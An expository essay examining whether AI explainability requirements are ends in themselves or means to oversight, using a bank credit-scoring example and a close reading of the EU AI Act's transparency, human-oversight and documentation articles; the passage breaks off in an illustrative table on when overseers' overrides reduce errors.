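# Whether explainability requirements for AI are ends in themselves or means to oversight and user empowerment

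## What explainability requirements ask for and how a means differs from an end

An explainability requirement is a rule that someone must be able to explain an AI system, or a decision made with it, to someone else. Such rules appear in statutes and codes of ethics. US credit law requires lenders to give refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, entitles people to information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU AI Act requires makers of riskier systems to design them so that the people using them can interpret and oversee them. These rules are among the broader transparency duties, which cover any disclosure about a system, including the fact that it exists. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about why explanation matters. Some treat it as a means, worth requiring to the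 extent that it helps people catch errors, enforce the law or look after their own interests. Others treat it as an end, something decision-makers owe people whether or not it changes anything.

In one example, a bank runs each loan application through a credit-scoring model, a formula that a software company has fitted to the records of past borrowers. The model gives one applicant a low score, and the bank turns her down. The software company is the provider because it develops the system and sells it under its own name. The bank is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work. Credit scoring is one of the uses that make a system "high-risk" under the AI Act, and the Act's main design duties apply to high-risk systems.

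Four people might now want an explanation. A loan officer is the overseer, whom the bank assigns to watch the system and overrule it where needed. He has to decide whether to let the score stand, so he wants to know if it rests on a mistake, such as counting a debt the applicant cleared last year. An inspector at the financial regulator is less interested in this applicant than in whether the bank is obeying the law against discrimination across many thousands of applications. The applicant herself, the affected person, may want to correct her file, dispute the refusal or do better next time. A citizen who hasn't applied for anything may want to know whether anyone could defend the rule that formulas like this one use to share out credit in their society. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, draw a similar contrast between the people who build a system,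 who ask whether it works as intended and complies with equality law, and those subject to it, who ask whether it treats them fairly and what they could do differently.

### Kinds of explanation

Suppose, for simplicity, that the bank's model is a sum. Everyone starts with 600 points, gains 2 for each year in their current job, loses 3 for each percentage point of income spent on debt, and loses 40 for each missed payment. The bank lends to anyone who scores 480 or above. The applicant has five years in her job, spends 40 percent of her income on debt and has missed one payment, so her score is 600 + 10 − 120 − 40 = 450.

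A global explanation describes how the system works in general, for example "debt and missed payments lower the score, and time in a job has little effect." A local explanation describes why the system gave one particular output, for example "this application failed mainly because of the applicant's debt and missed payment." The inspector will mostly need global explanations and the loan officer local ones, though a local explanation can lead an inspector to look for a wider fault.

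Local explanations often take the form of a feature attribution, which shows how much each input raised or lowered the output relative to a point of comparison. If the average applicant has eight years in a job, spends 25 percent of income on debt and has missed no payments, the average score is 541. This applicant scored 91 points lower, with 45 points due to debt, 40 to the missed payment and 6 to the shorter time in her job. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the output, such as "had debt taken 30 percent of your income, the bank would have lent." The bank would also have lent had she not missed the payment, but she can't change that now.

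Choosing between true counterfactuals is a general problem. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, describe the usual method, which treats each applicant as a point in a space with one dimension per input and looks for the shortest path to the region where applicants are approved. But which path is shortest depends on how one weighs a year of employment against a point of debt, and they note that US credit law gives no formal guidance on which measure of distance to use.

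The sum above is a readable model, which means a person can follow it from inputs to output unaided. Lenders have kept to such models for decades, using few inputs and simple methods, partly because the law requires them to give reasons. Selbst and Barocas describe a common method in which the lender builds the model so that a rise in any one input can only move the score in one direction. The lender can then rank the inputs by how far the applicant falls short of the ideal customer on each, and report the top four as the reasons for refusal. Building the model this way may reduce its accuracy.

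Other models involve millions of interacting values, which nobody can read in this way, so developers rely on post-hoc explanations, produced after the fact with separate software. One method varies a single input while holding the rest fixed and records how the output changes. Another fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case, and yields statements like "near this applicant's figures, each extra point of debt lowers the score by about three." A post-hoc explanation may or may not be faithful, where "faithful" means that it reports what actually produced the output. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare these simple formulas to Newtonian physics, which works well within its range and fails outside it. They also borrow an example in which no single number can capture "the importance of wings" in identifying an insect. Someone who sees six legs and four wings concludes that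 the insect is a bee. Learning that it has three wings won't change their mind, since it has probably lost one, but learning that it has two will, since it may then be a fly.

Listing reasons is also difficult when hundreds of inputs each contribute a little, because a full list is as hard to take in as the model and a short list is arbitrary. Selbst and Barocas point out that lenders have most use for post-hoc methods in these cases, because complex models often owe their greater accuracy to a very large set of inputs.

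### Three beliefs about why explanation matters

Selbst and Barocas reviewed writing by scholars, technologists and policymakers and identified three beliefs about the value of explaining a model: that explanation is good in itself, that it enables people to act, and that it exposes the basis of a decision so that people can evaluate it.

People who believe explanation is inherently good appeal to autonomy, dignity and personhood, and usually illustrate the point with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a faceless bureaucracy decides a man's fate without his understanding or taking part. Selbst and Barocas accept that explanation has inherent value, but say they lack the space and expertise to argue for it properly. They add that this value does not automatically outweigh accuracy or fairness when they conflict, and that it gives little guidance on what type of explanation to provide. They think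 its most legally usable part is procedural justice, the respect that a legal process shows to those who go through it. But the psychologist Tom Tyler, on whom they rely here, defends procedural justice largely by its results, since people who feel respected accept unwelcome outcomes more readily and obey the law more willingly. So a good part of what Selbst and Barocas classify as inherent good is actually a claim about effects.

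The belief that explanation enables action rests on the applicant's interest in learning what would get her the loan next time. Selbst and Barocas grant that this has real value, but they note that advice on how to pass takes the scoring rule as given and moves responsibility for a bad outcome from the people who designed the rule to the people who must live with it. If the bank's rule is indefensible, an applicant who learns to satisfy it gets a loan without making the rule any better.

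The loan officer, the inspector and the citizen all want to evaluate AI, each on a different scale. In the standard example, from medicine, Rich Caruana and colleagues examined a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were in danger and found that it treated asthma as a sign of lower risk of death. The records did show that asthmatic patients survived more often, but this was because they came to hospital sooner and got faster, more intensive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in danger. Once the model was open to inspection, anyone with a passing knowledge of asthma could see the fault.

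Selbst and Barocas ask what would have happened had the model linked survival to skin cancer instead. An expert could not have explained that link, but would have had no good ground for dismissing it either. They also discuss a well-known case in which an explanation tool revealed that an image classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They admit that while writing their article they disagreed about which animal stood in the snow and had to look it up. The explanation would have sounded just as convincing with the animals swapped. They conclude that a description of a model's rules lets people judge those rules only where they already have sound intuitions about the subject. Elsewhere, people would also need records of how the developers built the model and which alternatives they rejected.

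The ethics codes for AI also tend to treat explanation as a means to something else. Turilli and Floridi (2009), in *The ethics of information transparency*, had already argued that transparency is not an ethical principle in itself but a "pro-ethical condition", something that can enable or impair other principles. In 2018 Luciano Floridi and a group of colleagues compared six sets of AI principles and sorted them under the four classic principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and being just. They added a fifth, "explicability", which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. They presented it as enabling the other four. People cannot tell whether a system does good or harm unless they understand what it does, and they cannot sensibly decide what to delegate to it unless they know how it would act in their place. The High-Level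 Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body set up by the European Commission, adopted explicability in the ethics guidelines it published on 8 April 2019 (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). Some critics have objected that a norm which only serves other norms should not count as a principle. This is mostly a disagreement about the word "principle", since both sides agree that explicability serves the other four.

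### Means, ends and the replacement question

Philosophers have long treated "valuable in itself" and "valuable for its own sake" as one idea, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* still lists both among the ordinary names for intrinsic value. Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, an essay first published in 1983, separated the question of whether people value a thing as an end or as a means from the question of whether its value lies in the thing itself or comes from another source. A thing valued as an end can still get its value from another source. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value* (1999), credit Korsgaard among others with the claim that some things are valuable for their own sake although their value does not depend only on their internal properties.

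Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepts the two distinctions and amends them. She argues that valuing something as an instrument means valuing it for its effects, which is narrower than valuing it for the sake of something else. For example, a man may value his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, rather than for its effects or purely as a ring. She also separates the value a thing has from the way people value it. Money has only instrumental value, but a miser values it for its own sake.

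Someone who holds that an explanation is an end need not believe that explanations are good everywhere and for everyone. The reasons for this refusal might be valuable as an end only when the bank gives them to the woman it refused, and not when a stranger reads them. As the miser example shows, evidence that people want explanations, even badly and with no use in mind, does not establish that explanations have value apart from their effects. The ring example suggests a possible non-instrumental case for explanation, that it matters as a sign of respect. For a legal duty, the important distinction is between instrumental value, which a thing has because of what it brings about, and the value it has apart from anything it brings about. Value for its own sake, in this broad sense, includes the ring's value.

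One way to tell whether a duty to explain is a means or an end is to ask whether it would still have a point if something else fully met its purpose. Maya Krishnan applies a version of this test in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that in many cases where people complain of a "black box", they want an interpretable model as a means to something further, such as justification or non-discrimination, which they could achieve without interpreting anything. By treating one possible solution as if it were the problem, they rule out the others. Grote makes a similar argument about medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023). He argues that a model's opacity is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that the model works beyond the data it was built from, or to help clinicians make good decisions with it. He therefore compares explanation tools with evidence of the model's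 reliability and with models that are readable from the start.

Whether something else could replace an explanation of the refused loan depends on who wants the explanation and why. If a warning light came on whenever a score was wrong, and never otherwise, the loan officer could do his job without an explanation. The inspector could test for some kinds of discrimination by comparing the bank's decisions across groups. The applicant could plan with a simulator that let her try out changes to her finances, although Selbst and Barocas observe that such tools give her neither the specific reason for her refusal nor an account of the model's logic. It is harder to find a substitute that would let her contest the refusal, because it is difficult to argue against grounds she doesn't know. It is not obvious that any substitute would satisfy the citizen, or an applicant who has no further use for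 the information but still thinks the bank owes her a reason, and arguments from dignity start from these cases.

If an explanation is purely a means, lawmakers may vary its form for different audiences, replace it with something that works better, and drop it where it fails. Experiments can then be decisive evidence against a requirement. If explanation is also an end, an experiment showing that explanations don't work removes one reason for the duty, but some explanation is still owed. How much is owed, and how much accuracy may be given up for it, remains open. Replacements are also seldom as complete as the one in the test. No bank has that warning light, and explanation may be indispensable where it has no working substitute, even if it is only a means.

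Any use of the test should allow for a duty having several purposes. Selbst and Barocas remark that their three beliefs seem to match the purposes behind the notice that US law requires lenders to send to refused applicants. A single letter may therefore show applicants respect, help them plan and open the lender to scrutiny. A critic who finds a better way to help applicants plan has answered only part of the case for the letter.

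The other caution is that a duty can serve a further purpose and still give people a strict right. Legal systems give defendants a lawyer largely to make trials fair and verdicts accurate, but a judge may not withhold the lawyer because a defendant is plainly guilty. Similarly, if the law entitles the refused applicant to reasons, the bank must give them even if it can show that she would throw the letter away. The bank's duty holds until lawmakers decide that another rule would serve the purpose better and change the law.

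## How the EU AI Act connects transparent design, human oversight and compliance

The EU AI Act helps show what explainability requirements are for, because its drafters wrote a purpose into most of the duties. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public introduction to the law, presents opacity as a problem because it can hide unfair treatment. It is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which may make it hard to assess whether an employer or a benefits office has put someone at an unfair disadvantage.

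The four most important provisions are Article 13, on transparent design and the instructions that come with a system; Article 14, on human oversight; Article 26, on the duties of deployers; and Article 11, with its annex, on technical documentation. In the refused loan example, information passes from the software company to the bank and then to the loan officer under the first three, while under Article 11 it passes from the software company to the authorities. None of the four gives the applicant a right to an explanation, which comes from Article 86, in a different chapter of the Act.

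### What the software company must tell the bank

Article 13(1), which the European Commission's *Article 13* reproduces as amended to 27 July 2026, requires the company to design the system so that its operation is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its outputs and use them appropriately. The company has to think about this while it builds the system, but its success depends on whether people at the bank can interpret a score and use it properly.

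A second sentence adds that the type and degree of transparency must be appropriate "with a view to achieving compliance" with the duties that providers and deployers have under the next part of the Act. For instance, the bank must monitor the system, which is hard to do without knowing how it normally performs. The article therefore states two purposes for transparency, good use and legal compliance.

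Recitals, the numbered paragraphs before a law's articles, give the legislators' reasons but are not binding. *Recital 72*, the recital on transparency published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, first cites concerns about the opacity and complexity of some systems and the need to help deployers meet their obligations. Under the recital, deployers should be able to understand how a system works, evaluate it, and grasp its strengths and limitations. Transparency should also help them choose the right system before they use one, as when a bank compares two products.

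Much of this information travels in the instructions for use, which must be concise, complete, correct and clear, and comprehensible to deployers. Article 13(3) lists the minimum contents. Three items concern explanation directly:

- Point (b)(iv) covers, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output.
- Point (b)(vii) covers, again "where applicable", information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately.
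- Point (d) covers the measures for human oversight, including any technical measures that make outputs easier for deployers to interpret.

For the credit model, the instructions might state that the screen shows the four inputs that lowered each score most, and that this ranking is unreliable for people with short credit histories. The list also includes the system's expected accuracy, the circumstances in which it may endanger fundamental rights and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. A bank could learn a lot about the system from these items, but not why a particular applicant scored 450.

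### What the loan officer must be able to do

Article 14 concerns the overseer. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, and their oversight has a stated aim: to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements. The software company may build oversight measures into the product, such as a flag on unusual applications. It may also identify measures for the bank to carry out, such as a second look at scores close to the cut-off. Either way, it must supply the system in such a way that the overseer can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

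- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect and deal with faults and unexpected behaviour;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
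- (e) intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, for instance with a stop button.

Explanations bear most directly on (c), which can naturally be read as preparation for (d), since an officer who can't tell what a score means has little basis for departing from it. But he can use the power in (d) without an explanation. If the applicant shows him a receipt showing she paid a debt that still appears in her file, he can reverse the refusal without knowing how the model weighed that debt. Point (b) concerns a different kind of knowledge, about the officer's own habits. The Act's drafters mentioned the tools as an example but otherwise took no position on whether explanations help overseers catch wrong outputs in practice, which is an empirical question.

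Recital 73, on oversight, has much the same aim. It recommends, where appropriate, mechanisms that guide the overseer in deciding whether, when and how to intervene.

When a deployer uses certain systems to identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to verify the identification separately before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The legislators added this protection instead of requiring better explanations, so the human check serves as an alternative to an explanation, or at least as a supplement they trusted more.

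### What the bank must do with what it learns

The provider's duties would achieve little if deployers could ignore the instructions. The European Commission's *Article 26* therefore requires the bank, as the deployer, to follow them, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support those overseers. The bank must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, and must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, subject to other laws.

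Article 26(5) requires the bank to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. If the bank has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may create a risk as the Act defines it, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on the market. If EU financial law already regulates a financial institution's internal governance, the institution fulfils the duty to monitor by complying with that law.

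Article 26 also requires deployers to inform other people. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers that use a system listed in the Act's Annex III, such as one for credit scoring, to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that they are using it. The applicant therefore learns that a system was used, but not what it did. The information the bank received under Article 13 also helps it comply with the GDPR, because the bank must use it when carrying out a data protection impact assessment, the analysis of risks to personal data that the GDPR requires for some kinds of processing.

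### What the authorities receive

The European Commission's *Article 11* separately requires the software company to draw up technical documentation before it markets the credit system, and to keep that documentation up to date. The documentation must demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements and give national authorities and notified bodies (organisations that governments authorise to assess products) the information they need to check this. Small and medium-sized enterprises may supply the documentation in a simplified form, and the 2026 amendments extended this option to somewhat larger companies.

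The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the technical documentation must contain. The company must describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, what the system is supposed to optimise, how much the parameters matter, and any trade-offs it made to comply. It must also record its tests, including those for potentially discriminatory impacts. This gives an inspector a global explanation of the system, along with much that isn't an explanation, but nothing specific about an individual case, such as that of a woman whose loan a bank refused.

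The company's assessment of human oversight connects the two channels. It must cover the measures that Article 14 calls for, including the technical measures needed to help deployers interpret outputs. The documents the inspector reads therefore include the company's own account of how the loan officer will be able to make sense of a score. This lets the authorities check the oversight itself, at least on paper.

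### Two purposes and where they meet

Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, gave an early and useful account of how these duties fit together. They read the Commission's 2021 proposal literally, because the law was so new that there were no court decisions and few studies to draw on. They observe that in older fields of law, explainability is often a means to other ends. Under contract and tort law, for example, it helps to improve a product and to protect the people who use it or are affected by it. They argue that explainability is also a means to other ends in the AI Act, where it serves two purposes.

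Sovrano and colleagues find two kinds of explainability in the proposed AI Act. The first, which they call "user-empowering", enables users to use a system correctly. They find it in the first sentence of Article 13(1), in the recital behind it, and in the parts of Article 14 on interpreting and overriding outputs. The second, "compliance-oriented", helps people verify that a system meets the Act's many obligations. They find it in the second sentence of Article 13(1) and, most clearly, in the technical documentation. To describe a system's general logic, the provider must be able to explain the system in a way that lets it check conformity first, and lets the authorities check it later if necessary. Because the proposal generally aimed to reduce risk, they conclude that compliance-oriented explainability ultimately serves to limit the harm a system might do.

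The two jobs overlap, they argue, in the duty to suspend a risky system (Article 29(4) of the proposal). To comply, a user must understand in real time how the system is working and be able to foresee its outputs. Being able to stop the system empowers the user, and stopping it reduces risk, which is the purpose of the compliance rules.

In the proposal, "user" meant the organisation using the system, which in the loan case is the bank. This kind of explainability therefore empowers the loan officer or the bank, and the applicant benefits only indirectly, if the officer or bank uses that power well. Reading "user-empowering" as a promise to the public greatly overstates what Article 13 contains.

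The proposal also changed on its way into law, in ways that affect the reading:

| Subject | Proposal of 2021 | Text in force |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation using the system | "User" | "Deployer" |
| Explaining outputs, in the instructions for use | No separate item | Article 13(3)(b)(iv) and (vii) |
| What the overseer should understand | The system's capacities and limitations, "fully" | Its "relevant" capacities and limitations, "properly" |
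| Duty to suspend a risky system | Article 29(4) | Article 26(5) |
| Whom to inform of the risk | Provider or distributor | Provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority |

The two sentences of Article 13(1) are almost unchanged from the proposal, so the basic division still holds. The last row of the table strengthens the claim about overlap. Under the proposal, a bank that suspected a risk had to tell the company that sold it the system, and now it must also tell a public authority. A loan officer's observation can therefore lead to an official investigation.

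But the overlap extends beyond one duty. The second sentence of Article 13(1) refers to *achieving* compliance, though Sovrano and colleagues focus mainly on verifying it. The relevant obligations include those in Article 26, such as following the instructions and assigning competent overseers. A bank meets these obligations by using the system well. For the deployer, then, using the system well and complying are often the same activity, and they differ mainly when an outsider wants proof of compliance.

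Suspending a system also probably doesn't require as much understanding as Sovrano and colleagues suppose. Say the bank discovers that hundreds of refused applicants had clean files, or that approvals fell sharply the morning after a software update. It then has reason to suspect a fault and stop using the system, even if nobody there knows how the model works or could have predicted any of its scores. An explanation might show whether the fault is real and where it lies, but the bank can also use statistics on outcomes to meet its duty.

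Sovrano and colleagues then ask how to measure whether a system is explainable enough for the Act. They argue that a suitable measure must track how well explanations help people assess risks to fundamental rights, apply to every type of AI system the Act covers, suit the different goals of different audiences, and rest on public and reproducible results. None of the existing measures they examined clearly met every requirement. Measures based on asking people how well they understood something can be adapted to many goals, but they are expensive and hard to reproduce. Measures of how well an explanation captures causes are easier to apply, but they leave out whatever else the audience wants to know.

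They also separate explainability from truth, noting that false explanations can be of high quality, "especially in science". The distinction is defensible as a definition, but it fits badly with the purposes they found in the Act. A clear and convincing explanation that is wrong about what produced a score would do well on some measures of explainability, but it would also lead a loan officer to correct the wrong thing. If explanation is meant to serve good oversight, it has to be clear and at least faithful enough for the decision at hand.

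### Does the Act require explanations at all?

The Act clearly requires transparency, but it is less clear whether this includes explanations of individual outputs. That depends largely on what the verb "interpret" means.

Suppose the credit system comes with good instructions but no explanation tool. According to the instructions, the score estimates the chance of repayment over two years, about one in ten past borrowers with scores near 450 failed to repay, and the scores are less accurate for people who have recently moved to the country. A bank officer who has read them can interpret a score of 450 much as someone with no knowledge of meteorology can interpret a 70 percent chance of rain. But he can't explain why this applicant got 450. The company has done enough under a modest reading of Article 13, but not under a demanding one.

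The text supports the modest reading in several places. Explaining an output and interpreting it are separate items in the list of instructions, which would be odd if interpreting an output always required an explanation. The item on explaining applies only "where applicable", which suggests that a lawful high-risk system might lack the capability. Taken literally, this item obliges the provider to describe any explanation function the system has, but not to build one. The drafting history also supports this reading. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed that Article 13 should require providers to use all technical means available at the state of the art to make outputs interpretable, and should put deployers in a position to explain decisions to affected people. The adopted article contains neither clause.

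In *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*, Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023) argue that the Act neither requires techniques from explainable AI (XAI), the field that develops explanation methods, nor bans black-box models. In their view, the Act pursues its goals through documentation, information for deployers and human oversight. They see some sense in this approach because XAI techniques are still being researched and have technical limitations. Their analysis predates the final text, but the items on explanation that legislators added later do little to change its conclusions, because those items are qualified by "where applicable".

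The demanding reading also has support. Article 13(1) requires transparency in the system's *operation*, which seems to cover more than the meaning of its outputs, and according to the recital, deployers should understand how the system works. Annex IV requires the provider to assess which technical measures are "needed" for interpretation, so a provider can't simply declare that none are applicable. The overseer must also be able to override an output in a particular case. General facts about accuracy show how often the system is wrong, but they don't help the overseer much in identifying which applicant it has got wrong. For some systems, a local explanation may be the only practical way to give the overseer that ability.

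Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that after-the-fact explanation methods are unsuitable when the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests. In realistic cases, many different explanations of one output are available, so the giver can choose a convenient one. They recommend that lawmakers discuss openly what explanations are for, since other mechanisms can often serve the same goals better. Their objection applies more strongly to some relationships under the Act than to others. The software company and the inspector clearly may have opposing interests. A bank and its own loan officer usually have less reason to mislead each other, since both lose money on bad loans, though the company that sold the system still has an interest in making its scores look reasonable.

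Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, argue that transparency in the Act is a means to wider values, such as accountability and human rights, while researchers in explainable AI tend to treat it as an end in itself, a property of an algorithm that is worth achieving because AI systems are so complex. They think this "transparency gap" leads computer scientists to read the Act's broad aims as engineering instructions and then complain that the instructions are ineffective or impossible to follow. They suggest asking which design decisions help or hinder the kind of transparency the law is meant to achieve, without assuming that this is the same as making an algorithm explainable.

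Part of the confusion comes from vocabulary. Gyevnar and colleagues call a model interpretable if it is simple enough for a reasonably skilled person to follow without help, and explainable if it comes with software that generates explanations. A simple formula can be interpretable to a statistician but mean nothing to a layperson until such software presents it well. In Article 13, however, interpreting is something a deployer does with an output, and the article does not specify whether this requires a simple model, software that explains the model, or only good instructions.

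Gyevnar and colleagues add that transparency can help settle who is responsible for harm, a purpose that the division into user empowerment and compliance tends to hide. Laws aim both to prevent harm and to assign responsibility when it happens, and these aims may call for different kinds of transparency. If the bank wrongly refuses a thousand people, someone will have to decide whether the software company failed to warn of a known weakness or the bank ignored the warning. The instructions and logs are much more useful for that decision than an explanation of any one score.

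Their claim about the Act is convincing, but their claim about researchers gives little support to the view that explanation has value for its own sake. They mean that researchers pursue transparency as a technical target without asking what it is for. An engineer can spend a career making neural networks readable without thinking that anyone is owed a readable network. They also acknowledge that much recent work on explainable AI is about explanations for particular audiences, so researchers are less single-minded than the contrast suggests.

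The gap has practical consequences. Many explanation tools are themselves AI systems under the Act's definition. If a bank buys its scoring model from one company and its explanation software from another, it isn't obvious whether the law treats them as one system or two. Gyevnar and colleagues argue for one. They also found no guidance in the draft on how to certify that an algorithm is transparent. Two years later, CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), an issue paper from a Brussels think tank, still listed open questions about Article 13. CERRE attributes the central difficulty to the Act's breadth, since one article has to fit very different techniques and uses.

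No court has been able to settle the dispute, because the duties do not apply yet. The most plausible reading is that the Act requires a result, namely that deployers and overseers can interpret outputs, use them properly and step in when necessary. On this reading, the provider must include explanations of individual outputs where deployers and overseers can't do this otherwise. Good accuracy figures may be enough for a spam filter in a hiring office (if it counted as high-risk), but they often won't be for a credit model whose overseer has to decide on individual applications.

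### What the qualifiers reveal

The wording of Articles 13 and 14 suggests that an explanation is not simply owed, since one would expect such a duty to specify who owes it to whom. The articles instead qualify their requirements. The system must be "sufficiently" transparent, the instructions must cover explanation "where applicable", and the overseer must have certain abilities "as appropriate and proportionate".

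This does not establish that explanation is only a means, because legislators also qualify things they value for their own sake. European law protects privacy as a fundamental right but lets governments limit it where the limits are proportionate. A qualifier is informative only if we know what it is measured against. When a court asks whether a limit on privacy is proportionate, it weighs privacy against a competing interest, such as investigating a crime. Even if the court allows the limit, the person's lost privacy still counts as a loss.

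In Article 13, by contrast, "sufficiently" means transparent enough for deployers to interpret and use the system's outputs, and the article gives no reason to want more. A company that stops there has provided all the transparency it owed. People normally specify a means this way, as when they require a ladder to be long enough to reach the roof. Article 14 likewise requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use, so it requires less when the danger is lower.

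The other two phrases are weaker evidence. "Where applicable" may only reflect the variety of systems that the Act covers, some of which have no explanation function to describe. "As appropriate and proportionate" could refer to the overseer's needs, the provider's costs or both. The change from the proposal is stronger evidence. The proposal would have required overseers to "fully" understand a system's capacities and limitations, while the adopted text requires them to "properly" understand the relevant ones. Relevance depends on a purpose, and the purpose stated in Article 14 is to reduce risk.

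Legislators also accepted substitutes for some of the AI Act's requirements. Banks, for example, can meet the duty to monitor through financial law. More broadly, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, says that the Commission should be able to limit the Act's requirements for some high-risk products where existing product law gives an equivalent level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Because the test is equivalent protection, this reasoning would allow the Commission to drop the interpretability requirement if a machinery rule kept people just as safe without making a system any easier to interpret. Someone who thought people were owed an interpretable system would find this harder to accept.

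Recital 27 offers some evidence that explainability is an end in itself. It lists transparency, including "explainability", beside privacy and fairness among seven ethical principles from the High-Level Expert Group's guidelines, and doesn't present it as a means to the others. But the list doesn't settle how the principles relate to one another, and the binding articles always tie transparency to use, oversight and compliance. The right to an explanation in Article 86 is a better candidate for something owed to the person, though it has to be judged on its own wording. For Articles 11, 13, 14 and 26, there is a strong case that transparency is a means.

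### When the duties begin

Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published the Digital Omnibus, which took effect three days later. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that it postponed the part of the Act that contains all four articles. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring, sixteen months later than planned. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery and medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028, a delay of twelve months.

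According to the amending law, technical standards arrived late and national governments prepared slowly, which together made compliance more burdensome than expected. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who had already criticised the Act for asking too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has mostly bought itself time. This seems right for Articles 13 and 14, whose transparency and oversight requirements are unchanged. We can infer little about the purpose of these requirements from their postponement, since legislators postpone rights as readily as technical rules.

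The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on high-risk systems. The professional association IAPP reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that missing this deadline did much to speed the Omnibus through. More than 110 European businesses had joined the lobbying for a two-year pause. The Commission published a draft on 19 May and opened it for comment until 23 June, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

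The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system counts as high-risk. They leave the requirements for such systems, and the duties of providers and deployers, to later guidelines. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum includes forthcoming final guidelines on classification and others on risk management and quality management, but no separate entry for Article 13 or Article 14. A company designing a credit model now, for sale in 2028, therefore has to decide for itself whether a loan officer can "interpret" a score without knowing what produced it.

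## How explanations are meant to help an overseer overrule wrong outputs, and whether they do

The AI Act's drafters expected that people who can interpret an output would be better at catching a wrong one. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists "Transparency and explainable AI improve human oversight" among the assumptions people make about oversight. Researchers have tested this assumption many times, usually by giving people a machine's advice with or without an explanation and counting how often they follow it when it is right and when it is wrong.

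### What the overseer has to do

The loan officer reads the score and the explanation, judges whether the score is right, and accepts or overrides it. Suppose the system recommends refusal and lists the applicant's debts and her missed payment as the main reasons. The officer might find that a reason is false because she has already paid off one of the debts. With another model, he might find that a reason is true but indefensible, for example that her score was lowered because she is a woman.

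Both discoveries depend on knowledge from outside the model. If the officer has only the model's figures and explanation, he can check whether they agree, but they may agree and still be wrong.

An overseer also needs time to overrule a wrong output. An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, describes how a self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in the United States in 2018. The car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted its driver to take over only 0.2 seconds before the collision. A loan officer has more time than that, but a bank can take most of it away by setting a daily quota of files.

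An overseer's authority depends partly on what happens to people who use it. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), overseers must know that they may override outputs, and doing so must not harm their careers in a workplace that measures them by how many cases they process. Otherwise, a human check can become a formality. According to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the roles people play in automated decisions, a person who merely rubber-stamps a machine's outputs provides no meaningful oversight, even though they have formally taken part in each decision.

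Finally, the officer needs an explanation he can check against the case, such as "The file shows an open car loan of 9,000 euros." An explanation such as "Debt lowered this score by 45 points" may accurately describe the model's arithmetic even if the refusal is wrong.

### When overriding reduces errors

Overriding improves decisions only if it removes more errors than it adds. Suppose a decision has two possible answers, such as lend or refuse, so that reversing a wrong answer always gives the right one. Let *e* be the model's error rate, *d* the share of its wrong outputs that the overseer overrides, and *f* the share of its right outputs that he overrides. Out of all cases, he corrects a fraction *e* × *d* and spoils a fraction (1 − *e*) × *f*. The total number of errors therefore falls only if

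*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Take 1,000 loan applications, of which the model gets 100 wrong. The figures below are made up to illustrate the condition.

| | Wrong outputs overridden (of 100) | Right outputs overridden (of 900) | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 0 | 100 |
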